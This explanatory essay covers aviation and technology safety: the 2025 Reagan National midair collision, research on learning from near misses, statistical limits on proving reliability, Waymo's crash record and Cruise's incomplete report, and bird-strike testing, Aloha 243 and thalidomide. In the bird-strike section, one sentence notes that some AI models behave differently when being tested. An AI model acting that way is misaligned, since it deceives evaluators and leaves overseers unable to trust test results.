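Helicopter Route 4 ran along the east bank of the Potomac, opposite Reagan National Airport. Planes landing on runway 33 crossed it at low altitude. A helicopter flying over the shoreline at 200 feet, the highest altitude allowed, would pass about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach.

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk on a training flight was flying above that limit. Its crew twice told the controller that they could see the approaching jet and would keep clear of it. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard.

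*The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes warnings that preceded the collision. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A group of the airport's tower controllers then proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. They recalled that senior FAA managers never properly explained why they did not adopt it. The FAA also refused the controllers' request to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, because such markings were meant for hazards on the ground.

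The FAA also had plenty of data. One of its systems, designed to find risky events automatically, produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, because they mostly checked whether somebody had broken a rule. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, studied its own pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's measurements of how close aircraft had come. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they flew too high. Pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the previous year.

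Helicopter operators rarely learned that they had set off a collision alarm in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures once it found out.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's decisions first in its finding of probable cause. The agency had placed the helicopter route too close to the runway approach, and had neither reviewed the route regularly nor acted on proposals to reduce the risk. It also relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. The board listed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airliner and the overloaded controllers as further causes. It also blamed the Army for not making sure that pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

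In March 2025 the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts, more than a decade after the controllers first proposed doing so. Other changes need new equipment. Most aircraft near busy airports must already broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, but few have to carry ADS-B In, which shows the crew where other aircraft are. In November 2024 the FAA told the NTSB that it would not extend its ADS-B rules. In *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, Ryan (2026) reports that in the board's simulations, ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

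The Senate passed a bill in December 2025, and the House passed a different one in April 2026. Negotiators announced a final agreement on 7 December 2026. It requires ADS-B In by 2031, according to Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that routine military flights will no longer be exempt from broadcasting their position, and that the FAA must review the safety of helicopter routes nationwide. Congress had not voted on the agreement, but ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that leaders expected to include it in a large year-end package of bills.

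The warning that mattered is easier to pick out after an accident than before it. The shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and NASA's analysts now read more than 10,000 aviation reports a month. But this difficulty does not fully explain what happened at Davis-Besse, Thiokol or the Washington tower, where somebody had identified the specific danger and proposed a remedy before the accident. It is harder to know how often people wrote equally worried memos about dangers that never led to an accident.

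### Studies of learning

Famous disasters cannot show how often organisations learn from their failures, because warnings rarely become famous when people act on them. Several researchers have therefore studied the records of whole industries.

In "Learning from Complexity" (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan examined accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They found that airlines whose earlier failures had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates. They suggest that managers who see the same cause repeatedly settle for a simple explanation, such as pilot error, while a mixture of causes makes them look deeper. The benefit appeared mainly at specialised airlines. Airlines with a broader range of operations learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

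Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin studied large US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 in "Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes" (2007). They estimated the accident rate that each railroad would have considered normal, based on its own past rate and the rates of other railroads. Railroads close to their normal rate learned mostly from their own experience. Those far above or below it learned less from their own experience and more from that of others.

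In "Failing to Learn?" (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied orbital rocket launches worldwide since 1957. They counted each organisation's earlier successes and failures separately, then tested how well each count predicted the result of the next launch. Failures led to more improvement than successes did, and the benefit lasted longer. Organisations also learned more from major failures than from minor ones.

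That last result is discouraging, because near misses are usually recorded as successes or very small failures. Haunschild and Sullivan's result is more encouraging, because their measure included incidents as well as accidents. But they studied the variety of causes, not the severity of each event, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other.

None of these studies can prove that learning caused the improvement. Imagine 100 identical railroads that each average two accidents a year. In any year, about five of them will have five or more accidents by bad luck. The next year, those five will again average about two, so their accidents will fall by more than half even though nobody has learned anything. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying experience over many years and comparing each company with itself over time. But a serious accident brings inspectors and lawsuits,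 which may force changes that managers would not have made on their own. Companies with very bad records may go bankrupt and drop out of the data. And an airline that starts to take safety seriously may report more incidents and have fewer accidents, even if it learns nothing from the reports.

Experiments avoid these problems, though they study individuals in imaginary situations. In "How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk" (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge the manager of a fictional spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

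In another experiment, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when a severe storm was almost certain. They knew such a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Some also learned that the rover had already come through storms unharmed. About three quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

Part of this difference may be reasonable, since a rover that has survived several storms may be tougher than the official estimate suggests. But Dillon and Tinsley had given everyone the same estimate, and they concluded that the earlier escapes made the danger feel smaller without changing people's view of the odds. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, they found that people became bolder when a near miss was described as a disaster that had not happened, but more cautious when the description emphasised how nearly it had.

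Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar split among real airlines in "Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses" (2016), which used US data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

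## How much a clean record proves

Most flights pass without even a near miss, and managers tend to take a long run of such flights as proof of safety. The run is evidence, but its strength, which statisticians can calculate, depends on the amount of use rather than the number of years. Concorde flew for 24 years without a fatal crash, but it made comparatively few flights, so its record proved little.

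### The bound for zero failures

If accidents happen at random, at a constant average rate *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *T* miles is exp(−*rT*), where *rT* is the average number of accidents over that distance. That chance is about 37 per cent when the average is one and about 5 per cent when it is three.

A system with an accident rate of about 3/*T* per mile would still cover *T* miles without an accident one time in twenty. (The exact multiplier is 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20.) A system with a higher rate would do so less often. Statisticians therefore say that a clean record over *T* miles gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*T*. This does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being that safe.

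The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*. By the rule of three, which divides three by the number of flights without a loss, that record could not rule out a risk of about one in eight per flight. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the risk at one in 100,000. To support that figure with flights alone, they would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

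In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They started from the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, the distance that self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

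| Miles needed, at 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that cars are safer than human drivers, if their true rate is 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

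The requirement of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Small improvements are the hardest to prove, because similar death rates produce similar numbers of deaths. If the cars' death rate were only 5 per cent lower than the human one, the required distance would rise from 11 billion miles to 215 billion.

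### Starting from ignorance

Testing is even less practical for the computers that fly airliners. The usual requirement for a critical system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over thirty years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, worked out how long a test would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with one failure in ten billion hours would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

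The 3/*T* bound ignores anything that people knew about the system beforehand. Bayesian statistics includes it. An assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then adjusts those probabilities as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a test without failures should tell somebody who begins with no knowledge at all, and treated every failure rate as equally likely at the start. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of the rate *r* is *t*₀ exp(−*rt*₀), so high rates have become very unlikely. Averaging the chance of surviving a further *t* hours, exp(−*rt*), over all the possible rates gives a simple result:

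Chance of surviving a further *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 91 per cent chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000. The chance of lasting as long again is 50 per cent whatever the length of the test, so a 50 per cent chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

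Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is quite so ignorant, so they also tried a more realistic prior. In their example, the system needs a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours, but the assessor can test it for only 1,000. The test can raise the assessor's estimate to 50 per cent only if it was already 46 per cent beforehand, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

That makes the source of the prior very important. Engineers can justify strong confidence in a bridge before anyone drives over it because they have a tested theory of how it carries loads, build it much stronger than it needs to be, and change little from earlier bridges that stood up. They have less basis for such confidence in software. A program that handles the number 100 correctly may still crash when somebody enters 50, whereas a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50.

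A developer might instead argue that its method has always worked. If *n* earlier systems built the same way were all reliable enough, and the assessor knows nothing else about the method, the chance that the next one will also be reliable enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, and it takes 98 successes to reduce it to one in a hundred. Few developers have built 98 comparable systems. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

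### Reliability growth

When a program fails, developers usually find and fix the fault, then continue testing, so the program fails less and less often. Engineers call this reliability growth. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate it with test results from a military-style command and control system.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated average time to next failure | Test time divided by average time |
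|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time rose almost twelvefold, but the program's reliability rose less than fourfold. Each further improvement required more testing than the one before.

This happens because testers find frequent faults first. A fault that appears every ten hours will probably show up in the first week, while one that appears every ten years probably won't show up during testing. As testers remove the frequent faults, they wait longer for each new failure and gain less by repairing it. E. N. Adams of IBM found that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with a thousand such faults would fail about every five years, and repairing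 one of them would make almost no difference.

A repair can also fail or introduce a worse fault. Most mathematical models of reliability growth assume that repairs work, at least on average. An assessor who does not assume this has to watch the repaired program run for a long time, which brings back the problem of zero failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving because each repair is as likely to do harm as good.

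Butler and Finelli tested whether reliability growth could shorten the testing time. They fitted a growth curve to results from six experimental programs and extended it to the standard required for airliners. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed to meet that standard would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

### Ways around the problem

These results have sometimes led people to quote a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which nobody can prove anything about software. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a reassessment of their own earlier paper, denies that they ever set one. What an assessor can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. For example, the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor may need only a few lines of code, while an air traffic control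 network is vast.

Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. By 2020 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times as many as it had driven on roads. With that much testing, the assessor has to worry less about chance than about whether the simulator resembles a real street and whether the program that checks the results can detect a mistake.

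Another approach is to build a system that is easier to judge. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design in which a complex channel does the normal work and a very simple one can stop the system safely. Suppose the complex channel fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the simple one contains any fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most one in a million. A shared mistake, such as a misunderstood requirement, could still make both fail. If assessors allow one in 100,000 for that, the total is about 1.1 in 100,000. Most of that total comes from the allowance for shared mistakes, which is the hardest figure to check.

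Aircraft regulators can start with less evidence because they don't need it all at once. Test pilots may make about 1,000 flights before a new type enters service, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million by the time of *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). The paper suggests regulators initially need confidence only in the next six months of flying by a small fleet. If those months pass safely, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

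Conservative Bayesian methods guard against an assessor choosing a convenient prior. The assessor states only what the evidence can support, such as 90 per cent confidence that a car's death rate is at least a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Starting from that 90 per cent confidence, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, would be enough to show that the car was as safe as human drivers. If the initial confidence was only 10 per cent, the requirement rose to 476 million miles.

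Under this method, one death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because in the worst case the assessor's confidence had been in a nearly perfect car, and the death shows that this car is not one. A company would also have to justify the 90 per cent figure independently of the method, perhaps with a simple backup system of the kind described above.

A safety record can also mislead when its logs lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record a failure without noting whether the software raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They found that such logs can make even an assessor who is trying to be cautious dangerously overconfident in the software's reliability.

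### Waymo's record

Waymo now runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Its published record covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would have taken more than twelve years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock had thought it impossible to collect so many miles before selling the cars to the public, and Waymo instead collected them while running a taxi service.

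The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The numbers below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers (estimate) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
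| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |

These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. If Waymo's true rate of serious crashes were only 80 per cent below the human rate, the probability of its having three or fewer would be about 1 in 300. The count may be slightly low, because Waymo doesn't classify a crash as serious until it has a police report. But according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, similarly found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries. In a study of 25 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re, injury claims were also 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of recent cars.

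Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it says it has not driven far enough. At the 2025 national rate, human driving would have involved about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just show with 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo's record does include a death if fault is ignored, as it is in the other figures. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. With one death, the upper limit on Waymo's rate at the same confidence level is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

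If Waymo's true death rate is 80 per cent lower than the national rate, the company would need about 580 million miles of driving to have a good chance of showing that its rate is lower at all. At its early 2026 pace of around 50 million miles a quarter, it would reach that total near the end of 2027.

The lower rate of serious injuries suggests that deaths will be lower too, but Heinrich's followers were wrong to assume that different kinds of accident fall together. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96 per cent lower than the human estimate, while its rear-end injury crashes are only 48 per cent lower. A rare software fault could also kill people in a way that human drivers never do, and would not show up in the injury figures beforehand.

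### Disputes over the human benchmark

Much of the disagreement is about the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while its own rates are 0.56 and 0.67. The reduction is much larger in San Francisco mainly because the human rate is higher there. When estimating the human rate, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and busy districts have more crashes.

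Waymo also raises the injury figure for human drivers because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably favours human drivers slightly.

A crash rate can count either crashes or the vehicles involved. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. When a robotaxi hits an ordinary car, the company counts only the robotaxi's miles, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the robotaxi look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

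Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering benchmark, for example by comparing easy driving with an average that includes dangerous conditions. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers, and according to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a comparison with sober drivers only, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive.

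These objections matter most when the difference is small. If the correct human crash rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, Waymo's cars would still have 90 per cent fewer serious crashes. Koopman also worries that a good average can hide extra risk for some people. Waymo's figures show no sign of this for people outside cars. Its cars have 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists.

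### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Any such comparison depends on companies reporting their crashes honestly. Since 2021 NHTSA has required operators of self-driving cars to report crashes, and Waymo's counts come from those reports.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about twenty feet.

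Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and at some meetings a bad internet connection kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The company's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. The following month General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

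Cruise had reported the crash and the injury, so a count of injuries would have been correct. But the company left out how the car had failed, which officials needed to know to decide whether the other cars were safe to drive.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. According to *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, hours without failure count only for the same version of the software, used in the same conditions, because a small change in a program can greatly change what it does. Koopman makes the same point about self-driving cars, whose makers may update them every week. Developers of AI models, who often replace a model within months, have even less time to build a record.

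Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too few miles per version for a useful comparison, and that its safety checks before each release are the evidence that the new version is safe. The combined figures show that its process has produced safe cars on average, but a bad update could do a lot of harm before it noticeably changed an average over 271 million miles.

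Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's record can count towards a new one, using an example in which the old version had covered 69 million miles without a death. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. If they are 99 per cent confident, it needs about 19 million. If they are only 80 per cent confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the strong confidence in the original design no longer applies directly.

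Moving an unchanged car to a new place also raises the question of how much its earlier record proves. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car has passed all 200 test scenarios in its new setting. Adding 1,000 scenarios that it passed in the old setting raises the assessor's confidence only from 84 to 90 per cent, and more old scenarios would add very little.

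Waymo's recent recalls show both problems in practice. In 2025 its cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and it issued a software recall that December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software had reached all its cars. The fault was clearly still there, though the repair may still have helped, because Waymo has driven many more miles since then. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions linked to the fault, so the company's crash figures did not reveal the danger to children crossing the road.

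In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars after several drove past signs closing a freeway ramp (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only ordinary streets, so its good results were little evidence of how the cars would behave at a closed freeway ramp.

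## Why new hazards escape tests and forecasts

Waymo checks each new version of its software before releasing it, yet its cars drove past stopped school buses. Makers of engines, drugs and nuclear reactors also test their products and try to list what could go wrong, but some of the worst failures were missing from their lists.

### Birds and jet engines

A representative test resembles real use in every respect that affects failure. Such a test is hard to design even for an event as simple as a bird flying into an engine. The sociologist John Downer's *Epistemological Chicken* (2009) describes the bird-strike tests a new engine must pass to win FAA approval. Engineers fix the engine to an outdoor stand, run it at full climbing power and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. One test uses a single four-pound bird, or an eight-pound one for very large engines. Others use a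 volley of eight birds of a pound and a half each, or sixteen of three ounces each. The engine fails if it catches fire, throws pieces of blade through its casing or will not shut down. After the smaller birds, it must also run for five minutes without losing more than a quarter of its power.

Critics dispute nearly every detail of bird-strike tests. The rules set the weight of the birds but not the species, so engineers can use chickens, which jets rarely hit. Small differences in a bird's density can change the damage it does. When a cormorant wrecked an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline's spokesperson said that cormorants are meatier and bonier than other birds.

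A test with sixteen small birds also represents only a small flock. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway at Dallas. The FAA did not require a test with several large birds at once, although geese fly in flocks. In January 2009, a US Airways jet leaving New York hit a flock of Canada geese, lost power in both engines and came down in the Hudson River. Everyone on board survived.

In the engine test, a cannon fired birds at 200 knots, about the speed of an aircraft taking off or landing, but pilots may fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet. The FAA said that 200 knots put the most stress on the weakest part of the blade, but the pilots' union called this an unproven assumption. In 2023 the FAA added a test in which a bird enters the engine's core at about 250 knots, as it might during a climb.

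The tests are still useful. Engines routinely swallow birds without trouble, and Downer accepts that no efficient engine could survive every flock of geese. But he argues that passing the test proves less than it seems to. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) connects this to what philosophers call the problem of relevance. To be sure that a test is representative, engineers would need to know everything that affects failure, but they can reproduce only the factors they have thought of. De Havilland's engineers, for example, did not realise that stretching the Comet's test cabin beforehand would make it last longer.

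The problem grows with the reliability that engineers want to prove. Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that a system that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours has to cope with conditions that occur once in 10,000 hours. If it is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, engineers have to allow for conditions that perhaps nobody has ever seen. Some AI models are harder to test because, unlike an engine, they behave differently when they are being tested.

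### Parts that interact

Engineers can test every part realistically and still miss how the parts affect each other. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the software registered a brief false signal from the unfolding landing legs as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software had both worked as specified.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents of this kind are inevitable. He recalls in *The Montreal Review* that he began this work with a paper on Three Mile Island in 1979. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes two properties that make a system dangerous. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next too quickly or rigidly for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely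 coupled, because a crisis in one department hardly affects the others. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow thought a nuclear plant was both complex and tightly coupled.

Even careful engineers could miss this kind of accident because faults can combine in so many ways. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible groups of three. Suppose that simultaneous faults in any of 10,000 of those groups would cause a disaster, and that each combination has a one in a million chance of occurring in a given year. An engineer could reasonably dismiss each one, yet the plant would have a disaster about once a century. Extra safety devices may not help, because their parts create more combinations. Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not common, and he concluded that people should not build some systems at all.

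In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) summarises Perrow's account of Three Mile Island. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cooling water. Somebody had left the backup valves closed, and a hanging tag hid the light that would have shown they were closed. Then the relief valve stuck open, while another light indicated it had shut. This exact combination of minor faults might never happen again. But the most dangerous part of the accident was not a freak coincidence, because operators at Davis-Besse had faced a stuck relief valve and a misleading water level eighteen months earlier.

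Other researchers studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described American aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), and they and their colleagues also studied air traffic control. They concluded that such organisations stay safe by worrying about small failures, duplicating checks and letting front-line staff make urgent decisions. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

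In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticize both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow placed airliners and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. He rated mining and manufacturing as less prone, although mines and oil refineries have poor safety records. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents.

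The aircraft carriers are also weak evidence against Perrow's argument. Researchers watched them in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. A sailor who stops a landing at sea nearly always makes things safer, whereas a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly towards another aircraft. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, with wide gaps between aircraft that give controllers time to correct mistakes. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book in the same tradition, concedes that the units in the original research were not necessarily representative of their organisations.

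Perrow was right that complexity hides faults, but he treated complexity too much as a fixed property of each industry. Engineers can often choose a design that is simpler or gives operators more time to respond, though it may cost more or do less.

### Aloha Airlines 243

Engineers can also be wrong about how a single part behaves. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 had just reached 24,000 feet on a flight from Hilo to Honolulu when eighteen feet of its cabin roof tore off. The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights. The rush of air swept out flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing. The pilots landed on Maui with the other 94 people alive, eight of them seriously injured. According to the FAA's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, a passenger had seen a crack in the fuselage while boarding but did not tell the crew.

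Its skin consisted of metal sheets that overlapped by about three inches. Rivets held the overlap together, but Boeing meant the glue between the sheets to carry the load. Workers had to keep this glue very cold until they used it. Moisture condensed on it if they applied it too cold, and it began to set early if it got too warm. On some joints it never stuck properly. Salty moisture got in and corroded the metal, more of the glue came loose, and the rivets had to take the load. Small cracks then spread from the sharp edges of the rivet holes.

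Boeing had planned for cracks by dividing the fuselage skin into panels ten inches square with metal straps. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, opening a small flap of skin that would let the air out safely. Boeing's engineers tested this by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of cabin, and the skin flapped open as expected. They also pressurised a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, without producing a major crack. But that section was new, dry and properly glued. On the Aloha aircraft, tiny cracks at neighbouring rivets suddenly joined into one that was too long for the straps to stop.

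Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable engineering belief that turns out to be false. Engineers have to rely on theories and tests, which always involve assumptions, and no method is certain to identify the false ones before something fails. He concludes that some accidents would happen even if everybody did their job properly, so nobody is to blame for them.

Engineers can learn more from such accidents than from Perrow's. They learn little from a freak combination of faults because it is unlikely to happen twice. A false belief about metal affects every aircraft whose design relies on it, so the accident will probably happen again unless investigators find the cause. Once they do, they can protect the whole fleet. Downer also expects more epistemic accidents in novel designs, because engineers have less experience with which to correct their beliefs.

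The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970. Boeing changed the design in 1972 and told airlines to inspect the old joints. In 1987, after cracks had appeared in service, it issued a more urgent warning. The FAA then made inspections compulsory for only one pair of joints, although airlines had also found cracks in others. The Aloha roof failed at a joint that Boeing had wanted inspected but the FAA had left out.

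The NTSB (1989) pointed out in a letter to Aloha that the airline had already found a 7.5-inch crack at the same joint on another 737. Aloha's aircraft made about three flights for each hour in the air, twice as many as Boeing had assumed, and each flight strained the cabin. Inspectors worked at night, under pressure to have the aircraft ready by morning. The inspector who did the required inspection had received two hours of formal training in finding hidden cracks. Five months before the accident, he and a colleague missed cracks that their equipment should have detected.

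The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989) reported that the board voted four to one for its finding. The dissenting member wanted to spread the blame across the industry. Aloha's president said the airline had followed the rules and that many of the cracks had been undetectable.

Downer grants that people may read the Aloha accident differently, but says his argument does not depend on it. That is logically fair, since engineers must sometimes hold reasonable beliefs that are false. But at Aloha the false belief and the neglect were connected, because trust in the straps made poor inspections seem less dangerous than they were. The FAA's special inspection programme for ageing aircraft left out the thin cabin skin because everyone expected a serious crack to open a harmless and obvious flap.

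### Thalidomide

Boeing had tested the part that later failed, but nobody had tested thalidomide's effects on unborn children. The harm became apparent at birth, months after their mothers took the drug.

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. No national law required the company to prove that the drug was safe. Its scientists had given rodents very large doses without killing them, and the company promoted the drug as harmless. Patients could buy it without a prescription, and doctors recommended it to pregnant women for sleeplessness and nausea. Companies eventually sold it in more than forty countries.

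A single tablet of thalidomide taken between about the 20th and 36th day after conception could stop a baby's arms, legs, ears or internal organs from forming properly. Many women did not yet know they were pregnant, and nobody saw the effect until the birth about eight months later. The daughter of an employee at Grünenthal, the drug's maker, was born without ears in December 1956, before the drug went on sale, but nobody linked her condition to the drug.

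Doctors first noticed a different side effect. From 1959, some reported numbness and nerve damage in adults who had taken the drug for a long time. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing it for the US Food and Drug Administration, read one such report in early 1961. She asked the American distributor for more evidence, including evidence that it was safe during pregnancy. She never approved the drug, though the distributor had already supplied it to about 20,000 Americans in what it called trials.

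Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, Germany, began to investigate in June 1961 after a father told him about two affected babies in one family. Lenz visited families and asked what the mothers had been exposed to. At first about a fifth of the mothers mentioned thalidomide. When he asked about it directly that November, about half said they had taken it. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who went to Germany to study the outbreak, reported that many had thought the drug too harmless to mention.

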